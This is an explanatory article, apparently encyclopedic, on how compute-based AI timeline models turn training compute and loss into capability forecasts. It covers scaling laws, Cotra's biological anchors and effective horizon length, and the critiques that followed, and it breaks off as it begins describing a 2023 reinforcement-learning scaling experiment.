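# Loss-to-Capability Assumptions in Compute-Based AI Timeline Models

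## How a forecast gets from computing power to capability

Compute-based timeline models estimate when advanced AI will arrive by working out when developers will have enough computing power to train it. They usually forecast transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known early example is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The research organisation Epoch AI has published several models since.

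According to Epoch AI's later summary, Cotra started from computing power ("compute") partly for historical reasons. Many of the methods behind deep learning's success were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had bigger computers. Performance also improves with scale in a fairly regular way, and compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. But compute is an input, and a forecast of TAI concerns what a system can do. Each timeline model therefore needs a bridging assumption that converts training compute, or the resulting prediction error, into a level of useful capability.

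### Compute, tokens and loss

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total count for a training run. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, total compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared two models that show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^23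 FLOP. For nearly the same compute, Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a thousand times as much as Gopher's. But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that December.

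This compute most directly improves prediction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text is "the ship left port", and after "the" the model gives "ship" a probability of 1/8, then gives "left" 1/4 and "port" 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisals are 3, 2 and 1 bits. Their average, 2 bits per token, is the cross-entropy loss on those three words. With natural logarithms, the same loss is 1.39 nats per token.

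Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4, calculated as 2 to the power 2 with the loss in bits, or e to the power 1.39 with the loss in nats. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and loss as equivalent because log-perplexity is the loss. He also treats a predictor as equivalent to a compressor. A code based on the model's probabilities could store the three words in about 6 bits, and a better predictor would need fewer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. Much of what users see in a finished model comes from that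 stage.

Loss per token has an awkward dependence on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a different tokenizer cuts each of the three words in two, and that its model gives the whole phrase the same probability as before, 1/64. The total surprise is still 6 bits, but it now falls on six tokens. The loss drops to 1 bit per token and the perplexity to 2, though the prediction is no better. Dividing by bytes of text removes this effect. With their leading spaces the three words take up 15 bytes, so both models score 6/15 = 0.4 bits per byte. The general conversion, as *Byte Language Models* gives it, is

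bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

and it works because, in the words of *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019), the amount of information in a text "is the same independent of segmentation".

That makes bits per byte independent of how many tokens the text contains, but the tokenizer still matters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed this with untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over their vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. So bits per byte fairly compares how well two models compress the same text, but part of any difference may come from the tokenizer alone.

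In November 2026 OpenAI published data that forecasters now use: the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If OpenAI made no correction, the change would raise loss per token and hide some real improvement.

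### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this form:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even an ideal predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an earlier formula, for model size and training steps, that added two power laws with no constant, so its predicted loss fell towards zero as both increased. The five-parameter form, which includes E, is still in use, for example in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction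 Costs* (2026).

Forecasters want loss as a function of compute alone. For a given budget C ≈ 6ND, there is a best way to divide it between parameters and tokens, and along that path both penalties shrink at the same rate. The result is

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K collects the other constants. Turned around, the formula gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss L:

C = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

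The exponent 1/γ makes the required compute very sensitive to the choice of L. If α and β were both one third, for example, γ would be one sixth, and halving the reducible loss would take 2^6 = 64 times as much compute.

The scaling law also doesn't specify which loss corresponds to human-level performance. That loss can't be E, because L − E would then be zero and the required compute would be infinite. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, ran into this problem in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* and concluded that human level must lie some small distance above E, but the scaling law doesn't determine that distance.

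### Three steps to a date

A compute-based forecast estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), projects how much will be available each year, and predicts TAI for the year when the available amount overtakes the requirement. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language account of Cotra's report, describes this as the point when AI labs can afford to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do.

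Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure in symbols. TAI becomes achievable in year t if

A_t × I_t × F_t > T

where I_t is the money spent on a training run, F_t the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A_t a multiplier for better algorithms, and T the requirement. The model runs many simulations, each with its own random draws for these quantities. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which the left side has passed T.

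The product on the left is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It measures how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to match a result that used to take 10^26 FLOP, that training run counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

The physical part is comparatively easy to track. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5×, which multiply to roughly 5×.

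The software part is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho also doubts that a single multiplier can describe software progress, because much of the gain may come from better data and some improvements save more compute at larger scale. In one experiment Ho cites, switching from an older type of network to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A multiplier measured on small models could therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

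Forecasters had data on spending, chips and algorithms but not on the requirement T, because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. They derived T from the bridging assumption, which people who know these models well have tended to see as the weak point. Cotra called her measure of how much data each learning signal takes the largest source of uncertainty in her report. Karnofsky says technical reviewers found the related treatment of task type to be the report's most contentious part. Epoch AI describes one of its bridging parameters, which compares human judges of text with an ideal statistical judge, as perhaps the most subjective in its model.

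The loss data from late 2026 have not solved the problem. When OpenAI's curve came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post, quoted by thezvi, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Models with the same loss can also differ in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov scored open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI infers from many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores still rose over time, about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

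### What a change of bridge does to the date

A simple formula shows how much an error in T matters. Let effective compute be C₀ today and let it grow g-fold a year, so that after t years it is C₀ × g^t. It reaches T when

t = log(T/C₀) / log g

Now replace T with R × T. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the new waiting time is the old one plus

shift in years = log R / log g

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, and neither do T and C₀. If R is below 1, the shift is negative and the date comes sooner.

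At g = 4, changing the requirement by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) moves the forecast date by 1/0.602, or about 1.7 years. Physical compute alone has grown at close to this rate since 2010, at 4.4× a year according to Epoch AI. At g = 10, the same change moves the date by exactly one year. Multiplying the current 5× growth in compute by Ho's best guess for software gives g = 50, which reduces the shift to about seven months.

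| Change in the requirement (R) | Shift at g = 4 | Shift at g = 10 | Shift at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.7 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 1,000× | 5.0 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 100,000× | 8.3 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

A disagreement about loss can be converted into years in the same way. In the illustration above, halving the target for reducible loss multiplied the requirement by 64, which delays the date by three years at g = 4 and by 1.8 years at g = 10.

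The assumed link between compute and capability affects the forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, that spending would double every two years after 2025, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, those rates give an annual growth factor g of only about 2.5, so each order of magnitude in the compute requirement added roughly two and a half years to the forecast.

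The formula also assumes that g stays constant, but the forecasts do not. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Epoch AI's model limits spending to a share of world output and caps total algorithmic gains. As growth slows near these limits, the same factor R takes more and more years, and if effective compute levels off below the requirement, the requirement is never met. The conversion is reliable if effective compute reaches the requirement while growth is steady, but it gives too few years if that happens later.

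Forecasters have used three main methods to link computing power to capability. Cotra's report uses the effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bounds the compute requirement by the amount at which a trained expert could no longer distinguish a long stretch of a model's text from a person's. More recent forecasts start from measured capability and extend the trend in a benchmark index such as the ECI. Epoch AI combines that trend with compute data to estimate how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better software.

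## Effective horizon length in the biological anchors report, 2020

In 2020, the human brain was the only existing system with the range of abilities that a transformative model would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the brain to estimate how much computing power training such a model would take.

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Cotra recalled that Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had used the brain this way in forecasts from the 1990s. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000 or $10,000, which tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because it left out the search for the right program to run on that computer. In machine learning, that search is the training run.

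For her main estimates, Cotra wrote the cost of the search as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation a model does per "subjective second", P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples needed to train that many parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each sample takes. Cotra estimated F and P from the brain, and K and α from experience with existing networks. She had much less evidence for H, and found any value from one second to several years plausible.

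### From the brain to a model and its training data

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is about three or four words. In a 2022 walk-through of the report, Epoch AI repeats Cotra's example of a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's computing power but also reads 1,000 times as fast, and so does the same amount of computation per subjective second as a brain.

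The brain figure came from Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. In the interview, Cotra summarised its central argument, which starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is around 10^15 FLOP per second. Processing inside the neurons could add to this, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. The usual objection is that the brain does more computation than this estimate counts. Carlsmith considered many places where the extra computation might occur and found most of them implausible.

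Cotra then adjusted the brain estimate for two reasons. A transformative model would not need every human ability, which she thought might reduce the compute required by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (eyes, for example, have more resolution than cameras and take less energy to make), so she added about two orders of magnitude. The net result was ten times the brain estimate, or F = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, with a wide distribution around it.

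Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F. She found that in typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. She estimated that a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and dividing F by them gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Researchers would prefer fewer parameters because smaller models need less data, so she leaned towards the higher ratios and divided F by about 30. That gives P = 3 × 10^14, which is within the range for the number of synapses in a brain.

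The report models the number of training samples as KP^α, where P is the number of parameters. Theoretical results mostly suggested α = 1, meaning data should grow in proportion to parameters, while published measurements ranged from 0.37 to 1.39. Cotra chose a median of 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the samples. A calculation elsewhere in the report uses K = 1,700. With these values, a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or roughly two per parameter.

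### What counts as one sample

A sample's length depends on how soon the model gets useful feedback. Training makes small changes to a model's parameters and keeps the ones that help. Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before its trainers can tell, to a chosen degree of confidence, whether such a change made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* repeats this definition and calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons in the literature that its authors know of.

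In the interview, Cotra gave examples of samples of different lengths. A language model gets a score for each word it predicts, so one word can be a sample. An agent that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won uses 600 subjective seconds for one sample. A student who works on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before looking up the answer uses 3,600. For an animal under natural selection, the sample is a lifetime, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

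Delayed feedback increases the compute needed for training because the model has to run longer before its trainers learn anything. Sparse feedback has the same effect when each reward depends on a long chain of earlier actions. If the number of samples is fixed, doubling the length of each one doubles the total data. Cotra therefore assumed that the data requirement rises in proportion to the effective horizon length, H, which researchers later tested. H describes the feedback signal during training, whereas METR's later "task time horizon" describes the length of tasks a trained model can complete.

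Filan asked whether H was just another name for noise in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but different. An image classifier that finds out whether it was right only half the time needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. An agent making coffee gets a perfectly clear result, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, put the pot on, waited and poured. More parallel attempts do not shorten this sequence, though rewards for each correct step would.

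She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, so noise could stay inside the fitted constants. She treated horizon length separately because horizons were already getting longer. Agents trained on Atari games in 2015 looked about seven seconds ahead, while those trained on StarCraft and Dota by 2020 looked minutes ahead. Extrapolating from existing tasks alone would probably underestimate the horizon.

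### Three ranges of horizon length

Cotra split the possible values of H into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude. Within each range she used a log-uniform distribution, so, for example, H is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100.

The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds. Its lower end is close to the shortest horizons of problems that networks already solved in 2020. Cotra thought that training with these horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of paid work, mainly brief and fairly repetitive tasks. One example was customer service, where a call lasts a few minutes but much of what the model has to learn, such as how to write idiomatic English or answer the customer's last remark, shows up within a few words. A short horizon would be enough for a transformative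 model if next-word prediction taught it most of the concepts it needed and skills with longer horizons took little extra training. Several researchers told Cotra they found this plausible.

The long-horizon range runs from 10^6 subjective seconds (about 12 days) to 10^9 (about 32 years), with a median of about a year. Cotra's text gives the lower end as 8.8 hours, but this looks like a mistake because it is inconsistent with both the stated width of the range and the median.

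Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how much a transformative model would have to do. A transformative model trained in 2020 would have to double the size of the economy by about 2024. To do that, it would need to take over a wide range of jobs almost at once, or speed up research and development much more than tenfold. Either way, it would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. The training methods of the time were far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals need a few years.

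Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She expected them instead to use the existing, wasteful algorithm to train a model that develops its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced human learning in a similar way, by selecting over many generations that each lasted months or years. So it might take about a generation's worth of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better, in which case H would be months or years.

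By 2020 meta-learning had achieved little, which could have counted against this whole line of thought. Cotra answered with a calculation. Take a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

or about $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. (The report prints 10^11 inside the power, but only the parameter count gives its result.) No one had spent anything like that on learning to play new games, so the lack of success was not surprising. But the calculation only removes an objection. If meta-learning did not work at any affordable scale, the record in 2020 would have looked the same.

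The medium range lies between the other two, from 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds, with a median of 8.8 hours. Cotra considered it the most likely. Some valuable work gives feedback within hours or days, such as deciding whether to invest in a company or advising on a fresh legal or medical problem. She also saw several ways to shorten a horizon that would otherwise last months:

- People can reward actions that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth.
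- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, combine many of them into a long decision, and then train to reproduce the result directly.
- A skill learned on small problems may carry over to large ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition, for example, can add numbers of any length.
- The long-horizon part of a task may be simple and need few examples.

Cotra illustrated the last point with a simulated body that has to learn to walk, which is hard, and also which direction to walk in, which is easy but earns a reward only after 10,000 steps. If N is the amount to learn about walking and M the amount to learn about direction, the overall horizon is roughly

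(N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

When M is 1% of the total, this is about 100 steps. OpenAI's Dota agent may be a real example. A game takes about 20 minutes, yet the agent became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra thought these techniques could plausibly bring H down from months to hours or days, a reduction of two to three orders of magnitude, but reaching the short range would take a reduction of five or six. She also expected the techniques to need years of development, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time, whereas hers kept the probabilities fixed.

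Most real tasks mix several horizons, and Cotra was unsure how to average them. In one version, 1% of the data at a horizon of years is enough to account for most of the training compute. In another, a fraction q of the data trains skills that play out over one second, the same fraction of what is left trains ten-second skills, and so on. The remainder trains skills that play out over 10^9 seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew how to measure q for a transformative task, and Cotra noted that different intuitions about this mixture were an important cause of disagreement over timelines.

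### The effect of the horizon on the date

To see what H does by itself, keep the brain-based figures fixed at F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14. The requirement per subjective second of horizon is then

10^16 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP

This is the total compute required at a horizon of one second. A model of the same size requires 6.5 × 10^36 FLOP if the horizon is 10^6 seconds.

At Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes about 15 years. Using the fastest or slowest algorithmic progress in her range changes this only to 14 or 16 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her assumed growth rates turned out to be too low.

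The 15-year gap assumes steady growth, but Cotra's model capped both spending and algorithmic progress. Suppose a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and developers spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, as she projected. The one-second requirement then comes within reach in the mid-2030s. With steady growth, the million-second requirement would follow around 2050. But spending reaches its limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP in the early 2040s, and gains from better algorithms run out at about the same time or a few years later. These limits push the second date to the mid-2050s or beyond, so the gap in Cotra's model is closer to 20 years.

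### Six anchors and a median of 2052

Cotra based one "neural network" hypothesis on each of the three horizon ranges. She added three more biological anchors and gave each of the six a probability of being the best guide to the minimum compute required.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
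| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 to 10^3 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | not estimated | 10% |

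The medians for successive horizon hypotheses differ by factors of about 3,000, although the horizons differ by factors of only 1,000. The medians come from simulations in which all the inputs vary, and they don't match a simple multiplication of central values. For example, at 32 seconds the formula above gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 20 times the printed median. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post that released the report, that the estimates were "very much in flux". Epoch AI's walk-through gives different medians for the short and long hypotheses (10^32 and 10^37) and reverses the report's weights for them, giving 15% to the short and 20% to the long.

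The lifetime anchor starts with 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median to 10^27, in part because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. She then ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar had used, and partly discounted those up to 10^27, reasoning that some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. This moved the lifetime median to 10^28 and removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

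The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but uses only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network. If they could, the model that learns new video games would have cost two or three million dollars, and someone would probably have built it. She found the genome more useful as a rough guide to how much of the training data has to be long-horizon.

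To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second, a rate based on roughly 10^21 creatures with brains like a nematode worm's. She thought training was unlikely to take more than the resulting 10^41 FLOP. By this estimate, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first nervous systems.

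Cotra called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that leaned conservative, and gave an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work with 2020 methods. However, the medium-horizon hypothesis matters most for the median. The three hypotheses that require the least compute (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) have 35% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis, though this is only a rough guide because the distributions are wide and overlap heavily.

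To get dates, Cotra reduced each requirement over time to allow for better algorithms. The medium-horizon requirement, for example, halved every two years but could fall by at most a factor of 1,000, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. She then compared the requirements with the compute developers could afford each year. For the 10% of cases in which none of the anchors worked, she assumed no TAI this century. According to Epoch AI, this gave a probability of TAI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the median in 2052.

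Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative. The calculation estimates when someone could afford the training run. She thought it overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, when there could be obstacles such as regulation or a lack of data, and understated it later, when researchers might have found cheaper methods. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave the 2020 report's bottom line as a roughly 15% probability of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

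### The inputs Cotra was least sure of

Cotra named effective horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty within the neural network hypotheses. When Filan asked in the interview which inputs to the whole model were most important to get right, Cotra ranked the brain's FLOP per second first and horizon length second.

These answers are compatible. The brain estimate enters all six anchors, and in the neural network hypotheses a larger model also needs more samples. With α = 0.8, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate therefore multiplies the requirement by 10^1.8, or about 63, while a tenfold longer horizon multiplies it by only ten. But the horizon could lie anywhere across nine orders of magnitude, and no study like Carlsmith's was available to narrow that range.

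Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her model. She described the choice of weights for the anchors as the most subjective step, and it drew most of the criticism she received. Some critics thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough to train TAI, while others thought nothing much below the evolution anchor would be. As a check, she tried equal weights on all six anchors, then on the three neural network hypotheses alone. Neither changed the median much. However, equal weights on all six substantially changed the probability of TAI within five or ten years, the period that mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions.

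## How horizon length was criticised, tested and reused, 2020 to 2023

If predicting text teaches a model most of what it needs to plan and carry out a research project, the compute requirement lies near the low end of Cotra's range, but it could be about a million times higher if the model has to learn from the results of whole projects.

### Building long tasks out of short ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who studied AI timelines, argued for the low end. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asked what developers would have built by the end of 2020. The largest training runs would have used about 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. The larger figure is roughly the median of Cotra's distribution, so her estimate implies about a 50% chance that runs of this size would produce TAI. Kokotajlo put the chance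 at 90%, or 99% before allowing for other people's views and things he might have overlooked.

He described five projects that could use this much compute. One starts with a model of 10^17 parameters that learns only by predicting text, sound and video. People then write a library of short functions that call the model, for instance to split a vague question into concrete ones or to score a passage for accuracy. Larger functions call smaller ones. To check an article, one function divides it into paragraphs, while others pick out the factual claims, write a search query for each and compare the results. An agent with a long-term goal would be a larger set of these functions that leaves notes for itself. Each call is short, so the model can learn to handle it from short samples.

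Kokotajlo still included some long-horizon feedback. He would run 50,000 of these structures for 10^8 calls each, or about three years at one subjective second per call, then reproduce the best ones and repeat this for 50,000 generations. That comes to 2.5 billion long samples, whereas Cotra's formula gives about 7 × 10^16 for a model of this size. Kokotajlo's smaller number might be enough because prediction has already trained the model itself, and selection only has to improve how the calls are combined. The two positions differ mainly in how many long samples a model still needs after it has learned from short ones.

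One argument that a model would need many tries at a key task is that text can leave out much of the work behind it. Cotra noted in 2022 that computer code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. A model could therefore become very good at predicting papers without learning how to do the research. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* also raised a practical problem: developers must find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively difficult.

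Pretraining on text could reduce but not eliminate the need for long samples. Researchers had fitted a formula for how much pretraining on text helps a model learn to complete code. If the same formula holds for a transformative task with a horizon 10^7 times longer than text prediction, training takes the least compute when the model is made about 1,000 times larger, because larger models transfer more of what they have learned. Training would then take about 6 × 10^5 times the short-horizon compute instead of 10^7 times, a reduction of only a factor of 16. The calculation is very speculative, since nobody knows whether the formula holds for such tasks or such large models, and different constants could change the answer completely.

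Kokotajlo's argument also rests on intuition, as he acknowledged, because readers have to imagine projects that nobody could run and judge whether they would work. But its effect on the forecast is large. He estimated that someone who put 80% probability on TAI requiring 10^35 FLOP or less, where Cotra put 50%, should expect TAI around 2040 instead of 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

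Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's framework but disagreed about its inputs. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought forecasters could not use the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need. In his view, when AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but almost nothing is known about the third.

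Yudkowsky's main analogy was to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He expected brains and AI systems to use computation just as differently, and thought comparing them by computation seemed reasonable only because people knew so little about how either uses it.

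He also argued that forecasters can't foresee which methods will matter. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted strong AI for about 2010. Most AI programs of that period had no large training phase, so Moravec had no reason to include the compute for training. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to improve results by putting much more compute into a single model. If developers build the first transformative system by a method other than training a very large neural network, it may not have an effective horizon length.

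Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He found this implausible. A smooth rate of improvement can describe progress within one method, but it misses cases where a new method does something the old one could not do at any realistic scale.

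Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it very unlikely that developers would build TAI by brute-force trial and error on long tasks, and he doubted that compute was the only major obstacle. But he still used Cotra's report to put bounds on when TAI would arrive, and he repeated this argument in his reply to Yudkowsky. Cotra's model can show when a very wasteful method would become affordable, even though it omits factors that will almost certainly matter. It differs in this from a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess.

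By 2060, on her projections, developers could pay to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take massive amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done. They would also have had 40 or 80 years to find something cheaper. Karnofsky therefore gave these probabilities, with the range of other views he could sympathise with:

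| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

These probabilities are partly a matter of judgement. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a 60% to 65% chance of TAI by then, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

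The bound holds only if the wasteful method would work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most directly about this. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for TAI. Events since then have favoured Karnofsky on this point, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective credits Cotra's report with getting the scaling hypothesis right, though not the date. But later models aren't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess, because developers have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

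Yudkowsky also accepted that calling the estimate uninformative and calling it too late were separate criticisms. He now held that the biological calculation provides very little information about dates, and that his own views imply dates earlier than the estimate. He avoided naming a year, but *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 account of the dispute, mentions that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

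Forecasters can set an upper bound based on long horizons without settling whether short ones would be enough, so the bound is little help in estimating how early TAI could arrive. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The chance of TAI within 10 or 20 years depends on how much probability is at the low end of that range, so the horizon still matters a great deal for near-term forecasts.

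### An experiment with handwritten digits

These arguments assumed that a longer horizon multiplies the data requirement. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Their model classified one handwritten digit at a time, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each digit was drawn at random, regardless of the model's earlier answers.

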